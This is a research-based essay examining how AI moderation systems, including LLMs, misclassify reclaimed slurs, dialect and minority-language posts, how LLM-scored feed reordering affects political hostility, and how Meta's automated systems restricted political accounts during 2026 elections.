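A reclaimed slur is an insult that some members of the insulted group have adopted as a sign of pride or friendship. Outsiders still use the same word as abuse, so a classifier can't identify abuse from the word alone.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 English posts, 100 for each of three words: the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here, a slur against gay men). Four are made for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. Chance and Chang paired each with a related general-purpose model (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a small Llama-based model they call WildChat). The ninth was Perspective API.

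The correct answers came from members of the communities concerned, who had labelled the posts for an earlier study. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way and the rest were derogatory. Chance and Chang measured how well each system matched these votes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

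A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. If a system calls 59% of the posts reclaimed, guessing at that rate would match the majority on about 52% of all posts. A kappa of 0.30 then means the system matches the majority on about 66%, and a kappa of −0.10 means it matches on about 47%.

The nine systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been correct 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

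WildGuard did worst, with an accuracy of 37%. It flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers built it to catch harmful requests to a chatbot, so this result is a reason for caution about reusing it on social media posts, but it doesn't measure how well the model does its original job.

Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, nearly always as hate. This result is harder to excuse because the model's written policy defines hate as text that demeans or dehumanizes people for characteristics such as race, and a friendly greeting between members of a group does neither.

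Chance and Chang expected the general-purpose models to do better than the specialised ones, but found no consistent difference. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, WildGuard did worse than WildChat, and the other two pairs were close. A platform can't assume that a moderation model will handle these words better than the model it is based on.

### When the annotators disagree

All the systems did best on the b-word and most did worst on the n-word, where nearly every kappa was negative and the highest was 0.04. Chance and Chang conclude that moderation systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. The labels are too weak to establish this, though it may be true.

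The labels come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which recruited annotators through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Between six and nine people labelled the posts for each word, and they often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among several annotators, with zero meaning agreement at chance level. On whether a use was reclaimed, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word.

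The systems' scores follow the same order. If six people agree no more often than chance, their majority vote depends mostly on who happened to take part, and even a system that understood context perfectly would get a kappa near zero. The low scores for the n-word could therefore reflect bad classifiers or a question with no agreed answer.

Chance and colleagues regard the disagreement as a finding in itself, and their interviews support this interpretation. People's views of a word depended on their upbringing and their own history with it. Some posts were ambiguous for simpler reasons. Several used the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette, and some used the b-word to mean a dog.

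The annotators also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores were closer to the annotators' judgments when they imagined an outsider as the author. The scores differed from the share of annotators who would want the post reported by an average of 0.14 in that case, compared with 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. Perspective never scored a post containing the word below 0.40.

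Any classifier that sees only the text has to assume something about the author, because the same sentence can deserve different labels depending on who wrote it. A platform could give the classifier the author's race or sexuality, but it would first have to ask for that information or guess it, and many people would object to either.

### Adding definitions to the prompt

A platform that uses a policy prompt can try to fix these errors by rewriting the rule. Chance and Chang tested this by asking the models for a label first without definitions of the terms and then with them. They defined "reclaimed", for example, as a use that expresses pride, camaraderie or in-group identity. For ShieldGemma, they added to the hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation.

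ShieldGemma appeared to improve the most, with its F1 for reclaimed posts rising from 0.45 to 0.64. This score is higher when a system recognises more of the reclaimed posts and mislabels fewer derogatory posts as reclaimed.

But ShieldGemma had mainly become more lenient. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For the b-word, scores fell further for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones.

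Leniency alone can raise F1 this much when most of the posts are reclaimed. A program that ignored the text and labeled a random 36% of posts as reclaimed would have an F1 of about 0.45. Its F1 would be 0.64 if it labeled 70% as reclaimed, and 0.74 if it labeled all of them that way. A platform could have got much of ShieldGemma's gain by raising the threshold, and would have missed just as much abuse.

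With the prompt that added definitions, F1 also rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. It isn't clear that the definitions caused these changes, because the same prompt also told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the community. It also described the models as experts in sociolinguistics instead of content moderation assistants. The information about the author may have helped more than the definition of "reclaimed".

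Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Without definitions, the explanations cited features of the post, such as emoji, hashtags or a playful tone. With definitions, they repeated the prompt's wording whichever label the model assigned. "Reclamatory", a word from the second prompt, became the most distinctive term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. An author who receives such an explanation learns the rule but not what in the post broke it, which an appeal needs to address.

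The audit has other limits. With 100 posts per word, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Of the 300 posts, 141 come from DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers, so they may be harder to classify than ordinary posts. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and several generations have followed.

Chance and Chang also had to convert each system's output to "reclaimed" or "derogatory". They counted any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as "derogatory", although a post that uses a slur affectionately can be unsafe because it breaks a different rule. They also treated Llama Guard 3 as a model that prompts can't adjust, even though a platform can edit the model's list of harms.

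Their account of Omni-Moderation seems inconsistent. They say in one place that it returns scores for categories such as hate and harassment, and in another that it answered their prompts with a label and a written explanation. A service that returns only scores couldn't have answered that way, so its apparent improvement needs clarification before anyone relies on it.

### A dialect that sounds offensive to a classifier

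Before LLMs took over, classifiers had trouble with African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) gave the Perspective classifier pairs of sentences with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity, while "I saw his ass yesterday", an inoffensive equivalent in the dialect, scored 95%.

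They also trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. One classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher for African American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), but only because annotators had judged few of the African American English tweets inoffensive, so when the classifier flagged one, it usually matched the label.

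Some of those labels were probably wrong. Sap and colleagues asked new annotators to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them the tweet's dialect or its author's likely race. Either piece of information lowered the average rating of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone from 0.55 to 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets, so the problem wasn't confined to one group of annotators.

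Those classifiers are obsolete, but a company that trains an LLM on its reviewers' past decisions can repeat the mistake.

LLMs are themselves also prejudiced against African American English. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using a method from linguistics in which listeners judge a speaker after hearing the same message in two dialects. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, along with translations into standard American English, and asked 12 models, up to GPT-4, about the people who wrote them, without mentioning race in any prompt.

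The models associated the dialect with words such as "lazy" and "stupid" and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models returned guilty verdicts 68.7% of the time when those words were in the dialect and 62.1% when they were in standard English.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Training with human feedback improved the models' open statements about race without clearly reducing their prejudice against African American English. Larger models were better at processing the dialect but more prejudiced against its speakers. A company that checks its classifier only with posts that name a race could therefore miss this prejudice.

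None of these results measure how a model labels content for moderation. A model might rate a speaker less favorably and still correctly label a tweet about a bad dream as breaking no rule. But the paired tweets would make a good moderation test, because a fair classifier should give both versions nearly the same score.

The way a platform presents posts to a model may also affect dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate dialect and standard English versions of the same text separately and together, and found more bias when they were rated together. X's check for coordinated spam shows a model several replies from one thread at once, so a reply in dialect would appear alongside replies in standard English.

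One likely cause is a shortage of ordinary writing in the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because developers' filters remove it as offensive. These filters also apply a different standard from the guard models that developers add later. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared a blocklist of words with three guard models and found limited agreement, with kappas of 0.25 to 0.50, so developers may delete text that their own guard models would accept.

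### Five commercial services

Smaller platforms often buy moderation as a service. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. This table shows the results on two English datasets, one of short posts with mostly explicit hate and one with mostly implicit hate. Half of the texts in each were hateful.

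| Service | Explicit: acceptable posts flagged | Explicit: hateful posts missed | Implicit: acceptable posts flagged | Implicit: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Every service flagged more acceptable posts in the explicit dataset and missed more hate in the implicit one. The services seem to have reacted to particular words, an approach that flags people who quote or reclaim a slur and misses a politely worded claim that a race is worth less.

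Better thresholds would remove some of these errors. In both datasets, OpenAI's service had about an 87% chance of giving a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which is much better than one would expect from its error rates. Hartmann and colleagues criticise most of the companies for giving customers little help in choosing a threshold.

Changing the threshold can't fix a bias against the name of a group. The auditors replaced words for majority groups with words for minorities in otherwise identical sentences. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service and sample, and "gay" had a much larger effect than the average for that group. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall. Google's flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people in the implicit dataset, although only 200 were hateful. A local paper reporting on a synagogue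 or a Pride march would have reason to worry about using such a service.

Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of 928 texts counted as wrongly flagged. Of those that OpenAI's system flagged, 10% contained reclaimed language, 7% were in a dialect, and 6% were counter-speech (replies to hateful remarks). The auditors thought another 10% were hateful after all and were unsure about 13%, so the error rates in the table are probably somewhat too high.

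Counter-speech faces a further risk in long posts. OpenAI advised customers to split long texts into pieces of under 2,000 characters for better accuracy. If a split separates an insult that a resident quotes from the resident's reply, the service scores the insult without the reply.

### From a post in a small language to a label

A classifier can go wrong at more steps when a comment is in another language. For example, a reader of the clerk story might repeat the caller's threat in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and condemn it.

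The platform first has to identify the language. This is difficult for a short comment in Tigrinya, which shares its script with Amharic, a language with far more text online. If the software mislabels the comment as Amharic, the comment may go to the wrong classifier or to a reviewer who can't read it. Identification is also harder when people mix languages in one sentence or write their own language in Latin letters.

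The next step is tokenisation, which splits the text into tokens, the pieces that the model processes. The tokeniser learns common pieces from its training text, so an everyday English word is usually one token. A letter in the Tigrinya script takes up three bytes, while an English letter takes up one, and a tokeniser trained on little Tigrinya may split a single word into many fragments. The platform then pays more to process the comment, and the model has to interpret it from fragments that were rare in its training data.

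A model may not understand text in a minority language. *ORBIT* (2026) tested a model that checks claims against written evidence and pictures, keeping the pictures the same while varying the languages of the claim and the evidence across 81 combinations. Accuracy collapsed when the evidence was in Javanese, Welsh, Māori or Tigrinya, whatever the language of the claim. Putting both in the same language helped with widely used languages, but not with these four. The test texts came from Google's translation software, so bad translations may explain part of the collapse, and checking facts is a different task from spotting threats. Still, a model that can't follow evidence in Welsh is unlikely to notice that a Welsh comment quotes a threat in order to condemn it.

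A platform can translate the comment into English before classifying it. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that translation worked better for low-resource languages than having Llama 3.1 models respond in the original language. That study measured the quality of a chatbot's answers, and a translation good enough for answering questions can still lose the word that makes a post abusive. The Bengali word "upojati" literally means "sub-nation", but many Indigenous people in Bangladesh find it offensive. A classifier given only the literal English would probably pass it. A classifier can also wrongly flag an affectionate word if its only English equivalent is an insult.

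Small errors at each step add up. If the software identifies the language of 95% of posts correctly, the translation preserves the meaning of 90% of those, and the classifier judges 90% of those correctly, only about 77 posts in 100 get through all the steps without an error.

A shortage of labelled examples makes it hard to improve the classifier or even to discover that it is failing. To work around this, *CREST* (2025) grouped 100 languages by similarity, translated training examples into 13 well-resourced languages drawn from those groups, and trained a small guard model on the translations. The model can classify text in all 100 languages without examples from most of them. This gives many languages a classifier they would otherwise lack, but the examples still reflect what was considered harmful in the original datasets, so they won't include a slur that exists only in Tigrinya.

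The last step is interpreting the rule. A policy prompt written in English may forbid "attacks on religion" or allow "news reports", and the model has to decide what those phrases cover in a society the prompt's writers may never have considered. Translating the rule doesn't settle this, because people often disagree about whether a remark is insulting even when they agree on what it means.

Tests in languages other than English mostly check whether safeguards miss harmful content. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reviews several of them and reports that LLM safeguards often weaken in other languages. One test has 75,000 prompts but covers only five well-resourced European languages, while another covers ten languages with 3,150 prompts. Many of the prompts are translations, which leave out local insults. The tests also use requests to chatbots, so they provide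 little evidence of how often a classifier would remove an acceptable post.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, has published studies of moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. The studies use interviews and surveys, which can uncover problems that a test designer wouldn't think of but can't measure a classifier's error rate. Real platforms have also made both kinds of error when moderating Arabic, removing posts that should have stayed up and leaving up posts that should have been removed.

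### Why LLMs may still be an improvement

Older classifiers needed thousands of labelled posts in each language, so platforms had little reason to build them for languages with few users. Meta has promised that its new systems will cover many more languages than its old ones. Even a mediocre LLM could be better than a reviewer who can't read the post, or no review at all, particularly for speakers who now put up with abuse because nobody at the company understands their reports.

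The audits give this argument some support. Perspective was among the weakest systems in Chance and Chang's test, though the LLMs also did poorly. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models process African American English better, and the models in both studies are far behind today's. An LLM can also use a written explanation of why a word is offensive in a particular place.

None of these studies compares a current LLM with both an older classifier and fluent reviewers on posts by native speakers. Until someone does, Meta's promise shows how many languages the company intends to cover, but not how well it will moderate them.

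### Retrieving a community's own explanations

In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tried giving an LLM the local knowledge it lacked. They worked with 22 people from Bangladesh's largest religious minority, Hindus, and its largest Indigenous minority, the Chakma. Over a month, participants shared posts they found insensitive but the majority often considered harmless, and explained what was wrong with them. This produced 132 examples, 53 about Hindus and 79 about Chakma people.

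When someone enters a post in Bengali, Mod-Guide searches a collection for similar examples and adds them, with their explanations, to GPT-4's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. GPT-4 then comments on the post in one of five roles, such as a teacher, a mediator or a judge. The community can add or correct an explanation without retraining the model, and an outsider can see which explanation the model received.

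One post told people who wanted the army out of the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where most Chakma people live, that they didn't know much. GPT-4 found nothing hurtful or insensitive in the post without the examples, but with them it said the post could seem dismissive and suggested more respectful wording. An Indigenous rights advocate who assessed the answers preferred the second one. A Hindu expert found most answers somewhat correct with and without retrieval, but thought GPT-4 alone was shallow on subjects such as the role of idols in worship.

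Retrieval didn't catch everything. One screenshot contained both "upojati" and an obscene Bengali insult aimed at Indigenous women, written in Latin letters. GPT-4 commented on "upojati" but missed the insult, with or without the community's examples. In another post, a man objected to people guarding Hindu temples and offered to help if the idols needed breaking. Mod-Guide, as mediator, called the post disrespectful and recommended mutual respect, but didn't mention the offer to break the idols, which a platform would most need to know about.

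The results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Two experts judged the answers to ten posts. A statistical test showed that retrieval changed GPT-4's answers, but not that it improved them. Fifteen users then chose the most useful of the five roles, and their preferences varied with ethnicity but not detectably with religion. Das and colleagues didn't measure how often the system classifies a post correctly.

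The test posts also came from the same collection that Mod-Guide searched, so it could often find the community's explanation of the very post it was judging. A new post would be harder to judge. Participants had found every example insensitive, so the study doesn't measure how many acceptable posts Mod-Guide would criticise.

That gap matters most for political speech. The post about the army was rude, but it was also an opinion on whether soldiers should stay in a disputed region. Mod-Guide only advises the writer, who can ignore the advice. If a platform used the same answer as a risk label and demoted the post, it would be taking a side in that dispute, this time the minority's.

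## Experiments on ranked feeds: what reordering does to readers

To find out whether demoting posts affects readers, researchers can give similar people different feeds and compare them.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 people who used X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An LLM scored posts for partisan hostility, software moved the hostile ones up or down, and the researchers asked participants how they felt about the other party. The experiment appeared in Science as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

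### A feed reordered by an LLM

The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* describes an experiment on X's For You feed. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed as it loaded, so the researchers didn't need X's help.

X sent posts in batches of about 35. A small classifier trained on GPT-4's labels for 45,000 posts first picked out the political ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post, such as whether it expressed dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with four or more yeses counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a third of the political posts that participants saw and roughly a tenth of everything in their feeds.

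The questions come from social science survey measures, which Jia, Lam and colleagues had turned into a score for ranking posts in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023). According to Piccardi and colleagues, that score matched trained annotators about as well as the annotators matched one another.

For the first three days, the extension changed nobody's feed. For the next seven, it ran two parallel experiments. In one, it demoted every hostile post for about half of the 727 participants. In the other, it added hostile posts to the feeds of about half of the 529 participants, taking the posts from the feeds of participants with the same politics. Everyone else kept their usual feed as a control group.

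The extension multiplied a post's position by its score and then by 10, and moved the post down that many places. A post in fifth place with a score of 4 therefore dropped 200 places. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, so most readers would probably not have seen that post, even though it was still in the feed. Jia, a co-author, told Northeastern University, "We didn't remove anything," and explained that removal might raise concerns about censorship.

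This table compares each treated group with its control group. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after (0–100) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| The same warmth, in surveys within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
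| Anger, in surveys within the feed (0–100) | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in surveys within the feed (0–100) | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

The effects are small, and some of the intervals nearly reach zero. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts were the cause. Participants were also unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

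The labels greatly changed what people saw but only slightly changed what they felt. The shift in warmth was two points on a 100-point scale, which Piccardi and colleagues compare to about three years of rising hostility between American partisans. That comparison makes the shift sound more lasting than anyone has shown it to be. The researchers took their last measurement the day after the experiment, when the differences in anger and sadness were no longer significant. Once they corrected for the number of tests, the treatment also had no significant effect on seven other political attitudes, such as support for partisan violence.

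The preprint found no significant effect on how much people used X, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* says that in the published results, people whose feeds were less hostile engaged slightly less, spending less time on the site and liking fewer posts. A platform that copied the method might therefore lose a little business.

The participants were American partisans who used X on a computer and were paid to take part. The researchers excluded about a quarter of candidates because their feeds contained hardly any politics. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that people overestimate how much problematic content the average user sees. If they are right, the same reordering would affect a typical user less.

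### How a news report could count as hostile

The LLM also scored news articles. When a post contained a link, the extension added the headline and description from the link's preview to the post's text and left out the web address. If someone had shared the clerk story, the text sent to GPT-3.5 would have contained a threat to burn down a house, with perhaps a sentence of explanation.

The prompts ask whether a message "expresses" support for violence, and a news report about a threat does not. But none of the eight prompts makes an exception for quotation or reporting. If the model attributed the threat to the poster, it could easily answer yes to the questions about violence and partisan dislike. Two more yes answers would move the story down the feed.

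Opinion journalism is also at risk, because under one prompt a post may show biased evaluation of facts if it discusses "a controversial issue with a certain political stance", as most editorials do. That quality alone isn't enough to demote a post, but Piccardi and colleagues found that four of the eight qualities tend to appear together: partisan animosity, distrust of people in general, avoidance of the other party's supporters, and biased evaluation of facts. Those four are enough for demotion. A post can therefore be labeled "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity" without supporting violence or anything else undemocratic.

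The LLM flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds. Republicans' feeds may have contained more hostility, or the model may have been more likely to flag conservative posts than similarly hostile liberal ones. The reordering affected readers from both parties about equally, but that doesn't show whether the labels were fair to the people who wrote the posts.

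The experiment also can't separate the effects of correct and mistaken labels, because the extension demoted every post the LLM flagged. It demoted an average of 85 posts per person per day, or roughly 200,000 over the week. If 5% of those demotions were of ordinary news reports, 10,000 would be mistakes, and the effect on warmth could look the same. Piccardi and colleagues published data on feelings, attitudes and use of X, but not on how much news people saw or what they knew about it.

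### Amplified compared with what?

Piccardi and colleagues compared X's feed with an altered version of the same feed. Most research on amplification instead compares a platform's feed with a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts a person follows, and this choice of baseline can reverse a study's conclusion about amplification.

Suppose a newspaper's posts fill 10 of the first 100 places in a reader's chronological feed on X and 4 of the first 100 in the For You feed. Compared with the chronological feed, For You shows 60% fewer of the paper's posts. But if the paper writes one in every 10,000 posts on X, a random sample of 100 posts would contain 0.01 of its posts on average, so compared with a random sample, For You amplifies the paper by a factor of 400. If For You would have shown 5 of the paper's posts without a mistaken risk label, the label reduced that number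 by 20%, and only this last comparison measures the label's effect.

Twitter ran the largest comparison of ranked and chronological feeds. When it introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random control group of accounts on the chronological feed, nearly 2 million of them active daily. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) measured amplification as the extra reach a set of posts had among people with the ranked feed, relative to its reach in the control group. If a party's posts reached 10% of people with the ranked feed and 8% of the control group, the amplification would be 25%. In six of seven countries, Twitter amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left, and it also favoured right-leaning news sources. Because Twitter assigned the feeds at random, this is strong evidence about the ranking system as a whole, but it doesn't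 show which part of the system was responsible.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the content of ranked and chronological Twitter feeds. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets from each of 806 people's ranked feeds, along with the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. The participants then rated the tweets without knowing which feed each one came from. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones.

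GPT-4 answered the same questions about the tweets' content and produced a similar pattern. That supports using LLMs to measure hostility across a feed, though the averages could match even if the model misjudged many individual tweets.

Milli and colleagues built a second baseline from the tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and partisan than the ranked feed, but mainly because people dropped tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

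*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, PNAS, August 2026) added readers' own values to the comparison. In autumn 2024, 715 American users of X completed a survey covering 19 values, such as tolerance and dominance. The researchers scored the posts in each person's Following and For You feeds for the same values. They counted a post as amplified if the algorithm favoured it compared with what the person had chosen to follow. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a reader's values (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026).

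Replies are a likely reason for the mismatch. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm seemed to give those replies a lot of weight. The pattern was stronger for Democrats, and Epstein told 404 Media that the reason was unclear (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that the reply predictor had been the main source of "ragebait". He said X had since given extra weight to replies to friends and cut the problem by an order of magnitude, but offered no data.

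### What a whole algorithm does to opinions

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, also used a chronological baseline, but they measured readers' political views. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, unfavourably. Hostility between the parties didn't change detectably.

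This result need not contradict Piccardi and colleagues, who found a change in hostility but not in other attitudes. They moved only posts with a particular label, while Gauthier and colleagues changed the whole feed, including who appeared in it and what those people wrote about.

People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the ranked feed having led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. A mistaken label might have lasting effects for a similar reason. If it leads a platform to hide a resident's posts from strangers for a month, the resident misses the followers those posts would have attracted, and removing the label won't add them.

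The study also found that X's algorithm demoted posts by traditional media. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of the two X timelines, likewise found less news in the ranked timeline, but the news was of better quality. Neither result shows that a risk label was involved. A chronological feed shows more posts from accounts that post often, and newspapers post far more often than most people. Some of the apparent demotion may come from losing that advantage, and some from X's ranking formula.

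*Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026), an article from the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, reports that the recommended posts in this study had about five times as many likes as the chronological ones. Good placement brings likes, but the algorithm also picks posts that are already popular, so a publisher can't expect a recommendation to multiply its likes by five.

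A feed's designers can choose other baselines, though every choice is debatable. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 American partisans on Bluesky, a smaller social network, to one of three feeds for eight weeks. The first ranked posts by engagement, the second was chronological, and the third gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) reported that the engagement feed amplified divisive and toxic political posts, and that the third feed reduced this without spoiling people's experience.

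An early version of the Bluesky study's plan called the third feed "representative". A referee objected in the peer review file that a feed with a fixed share of posts from each side and less toxicity was really meant to reduce polarization. The referee added that a feed that truly represented what people post might be the most polarizing of the three.

### An experiment on mistaken labels

To isolate the effect of a mistaken label, a platform would have to randomly choose which labels to act on. For example, it could spend a month tracking every post by a news outlet or local reporter that its classifier marks for demotion. It would demote a random half of these posts and record the label on the rest without demoting them.

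Afterwards, reviewers who don't know whether each post was demoted decide whether its label was right. They should include journalists and people fluent in the post's language, so that they don't simply repeat the classifier's assumptions. Among the posts they consider mislabelled, the demoted half differs from the other half only by chance and by the demotion, so the difference in reach is the effect of the mistake. Reviewing the posts afterwards also avoids delaying any news.

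To measure what readers know as well as what they see, the platform could randomise by town, cancelling demotions of local news in some towns but not others. It would then ask residents whether anyone had threatened an election official and when the recount would resume. Randomising individual readers would work less well, because people who saw the story would tell neighbours who hadn't.

Suppose 30% of residents know about the threat when the story circulates normally and 28% know when the platform demotes it. The experiment would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if people in the same town tend to give similar answers.

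Outsiders could run a smaller version with the browser extension. One group would keep its usual feed. For a second group, the extension would demote posts only if people had confirmed that they were hostile, and for a third, it would demote everything the LLM flagged. Any difference between the second and third groups would come from the LLM's mistakes. If both groups felt equally warm towards the other party but the third knew less about local events, the mistaken demotions would have left readers less informed without making them any warmer towards the other party. However, this version would test the researchers' labels, and it couldn't recover a story that X had kept out of every participant's feed.

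### Who writes the questions

There is a good case for ranking feeds this way. Platforms already rank posts, and ranking by engagement has promoted political posts that people say they don't want. Piccardi and colleagues slightly reduced hostility among supporters of both parties, using a model that is now several generations old.

But the same extension made people colder and angrier when the researchers ran it in the other direction, and most participants noticed nothing either way. Saveski told the science journalist Simon Makin that the framework was "very general" and could also be used to study well-being or mental health. A platform's owner could as easily score posts for respect for the police or confidence in the economy, and whoever writes the questions takes on Mr. Gates's role for millions of readers.

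Even the eight questions in this experiment contain editorial judgments. One counts opposition to bipartisan cooperation as a threat to democracy, so the model could flag a columnist for an ordinary political opinion, such as urging a party to reject a budget deal. The columnist can at least object to the wording, because Piccardi and colleagues published their questions, whereas X has withheld its prompts.

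One alternative is to let readers set the weight of each value themselves, as in the feed that Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025). The platform no longer sets the weights, but a model still classifies which posts express tolerance or dominance. The tweets chosen in Milli and colleagues' study suggest that readers may also use the controls to filter out people who disagree with them. Epstein raised the same worry about "value echo chambers".

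Milli and colleagues tested a compromise that ranks tweets by the reader's preferences and uses hostility only to break ties. In their small pool of about 20 tweets per person, this greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. If an LLM scored hostility in such a system, a mistaken score could push the clerk story below posts the reader wanted equally, but never below posts the reader wanted less.

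## Observation of platforms in use

Researchers running an experiment know what they changed, but people observing a working platform usually see only that a post or account has disappeared and rely on the company to explain why. In autumn 2026, Meta restricted accounts belonging to Brazil's president, an American protest movement and a US Senate candidate, all during election campaigns. Each time, Meta blamed errors in its systems.

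Nobody has shown that an LLM's risk label caused any of these restrictions. One restriction did follow from a risk label, but Meta hasn't disclosed what kind of classifier assigned the label.

| Case | What happened | Length | Meta's explanation | Did an LLM risk label cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lula, 23 September | Meta disabled an advertising account | Just over an hour | Its systems mistook an ad for impersonation | A risk label did, from an unknown type of classifier |
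| Lula, October | Posts lacked share buttons, and videos showed low view counts | Not established | Technical faults | No evidence that one did |
| Comments on Lula's opponent, October | Automatic translation reversed their meaning | Not established | Technical faults | No |
| No Kings, 17 October | Meta suspended an Instagram account | 90 minutes offline, over three and a half hours without posting | Network-security protections | No, if Meta's explanation is right |
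| Angie Nixon, 27 October | Meta suspended an Instagram page | About an hour | An error in automated systems | Unknown |

### Brazil's presidential runoff

In the best-documented mistake, Meta disabled the advertising account of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Brazil's sitting president, a month before his runoff against Senator Flávio Bolsonaro on 25 October. According to 24 Horas' *Tribunal Superior Electoral de Brasil prohíbe a Meta limitar contenidos de campañas* (2026), Meta admitted to the Superior Electoral Court that it had wrongly identified an ad as a possible attempt to impersonate a government social programme.

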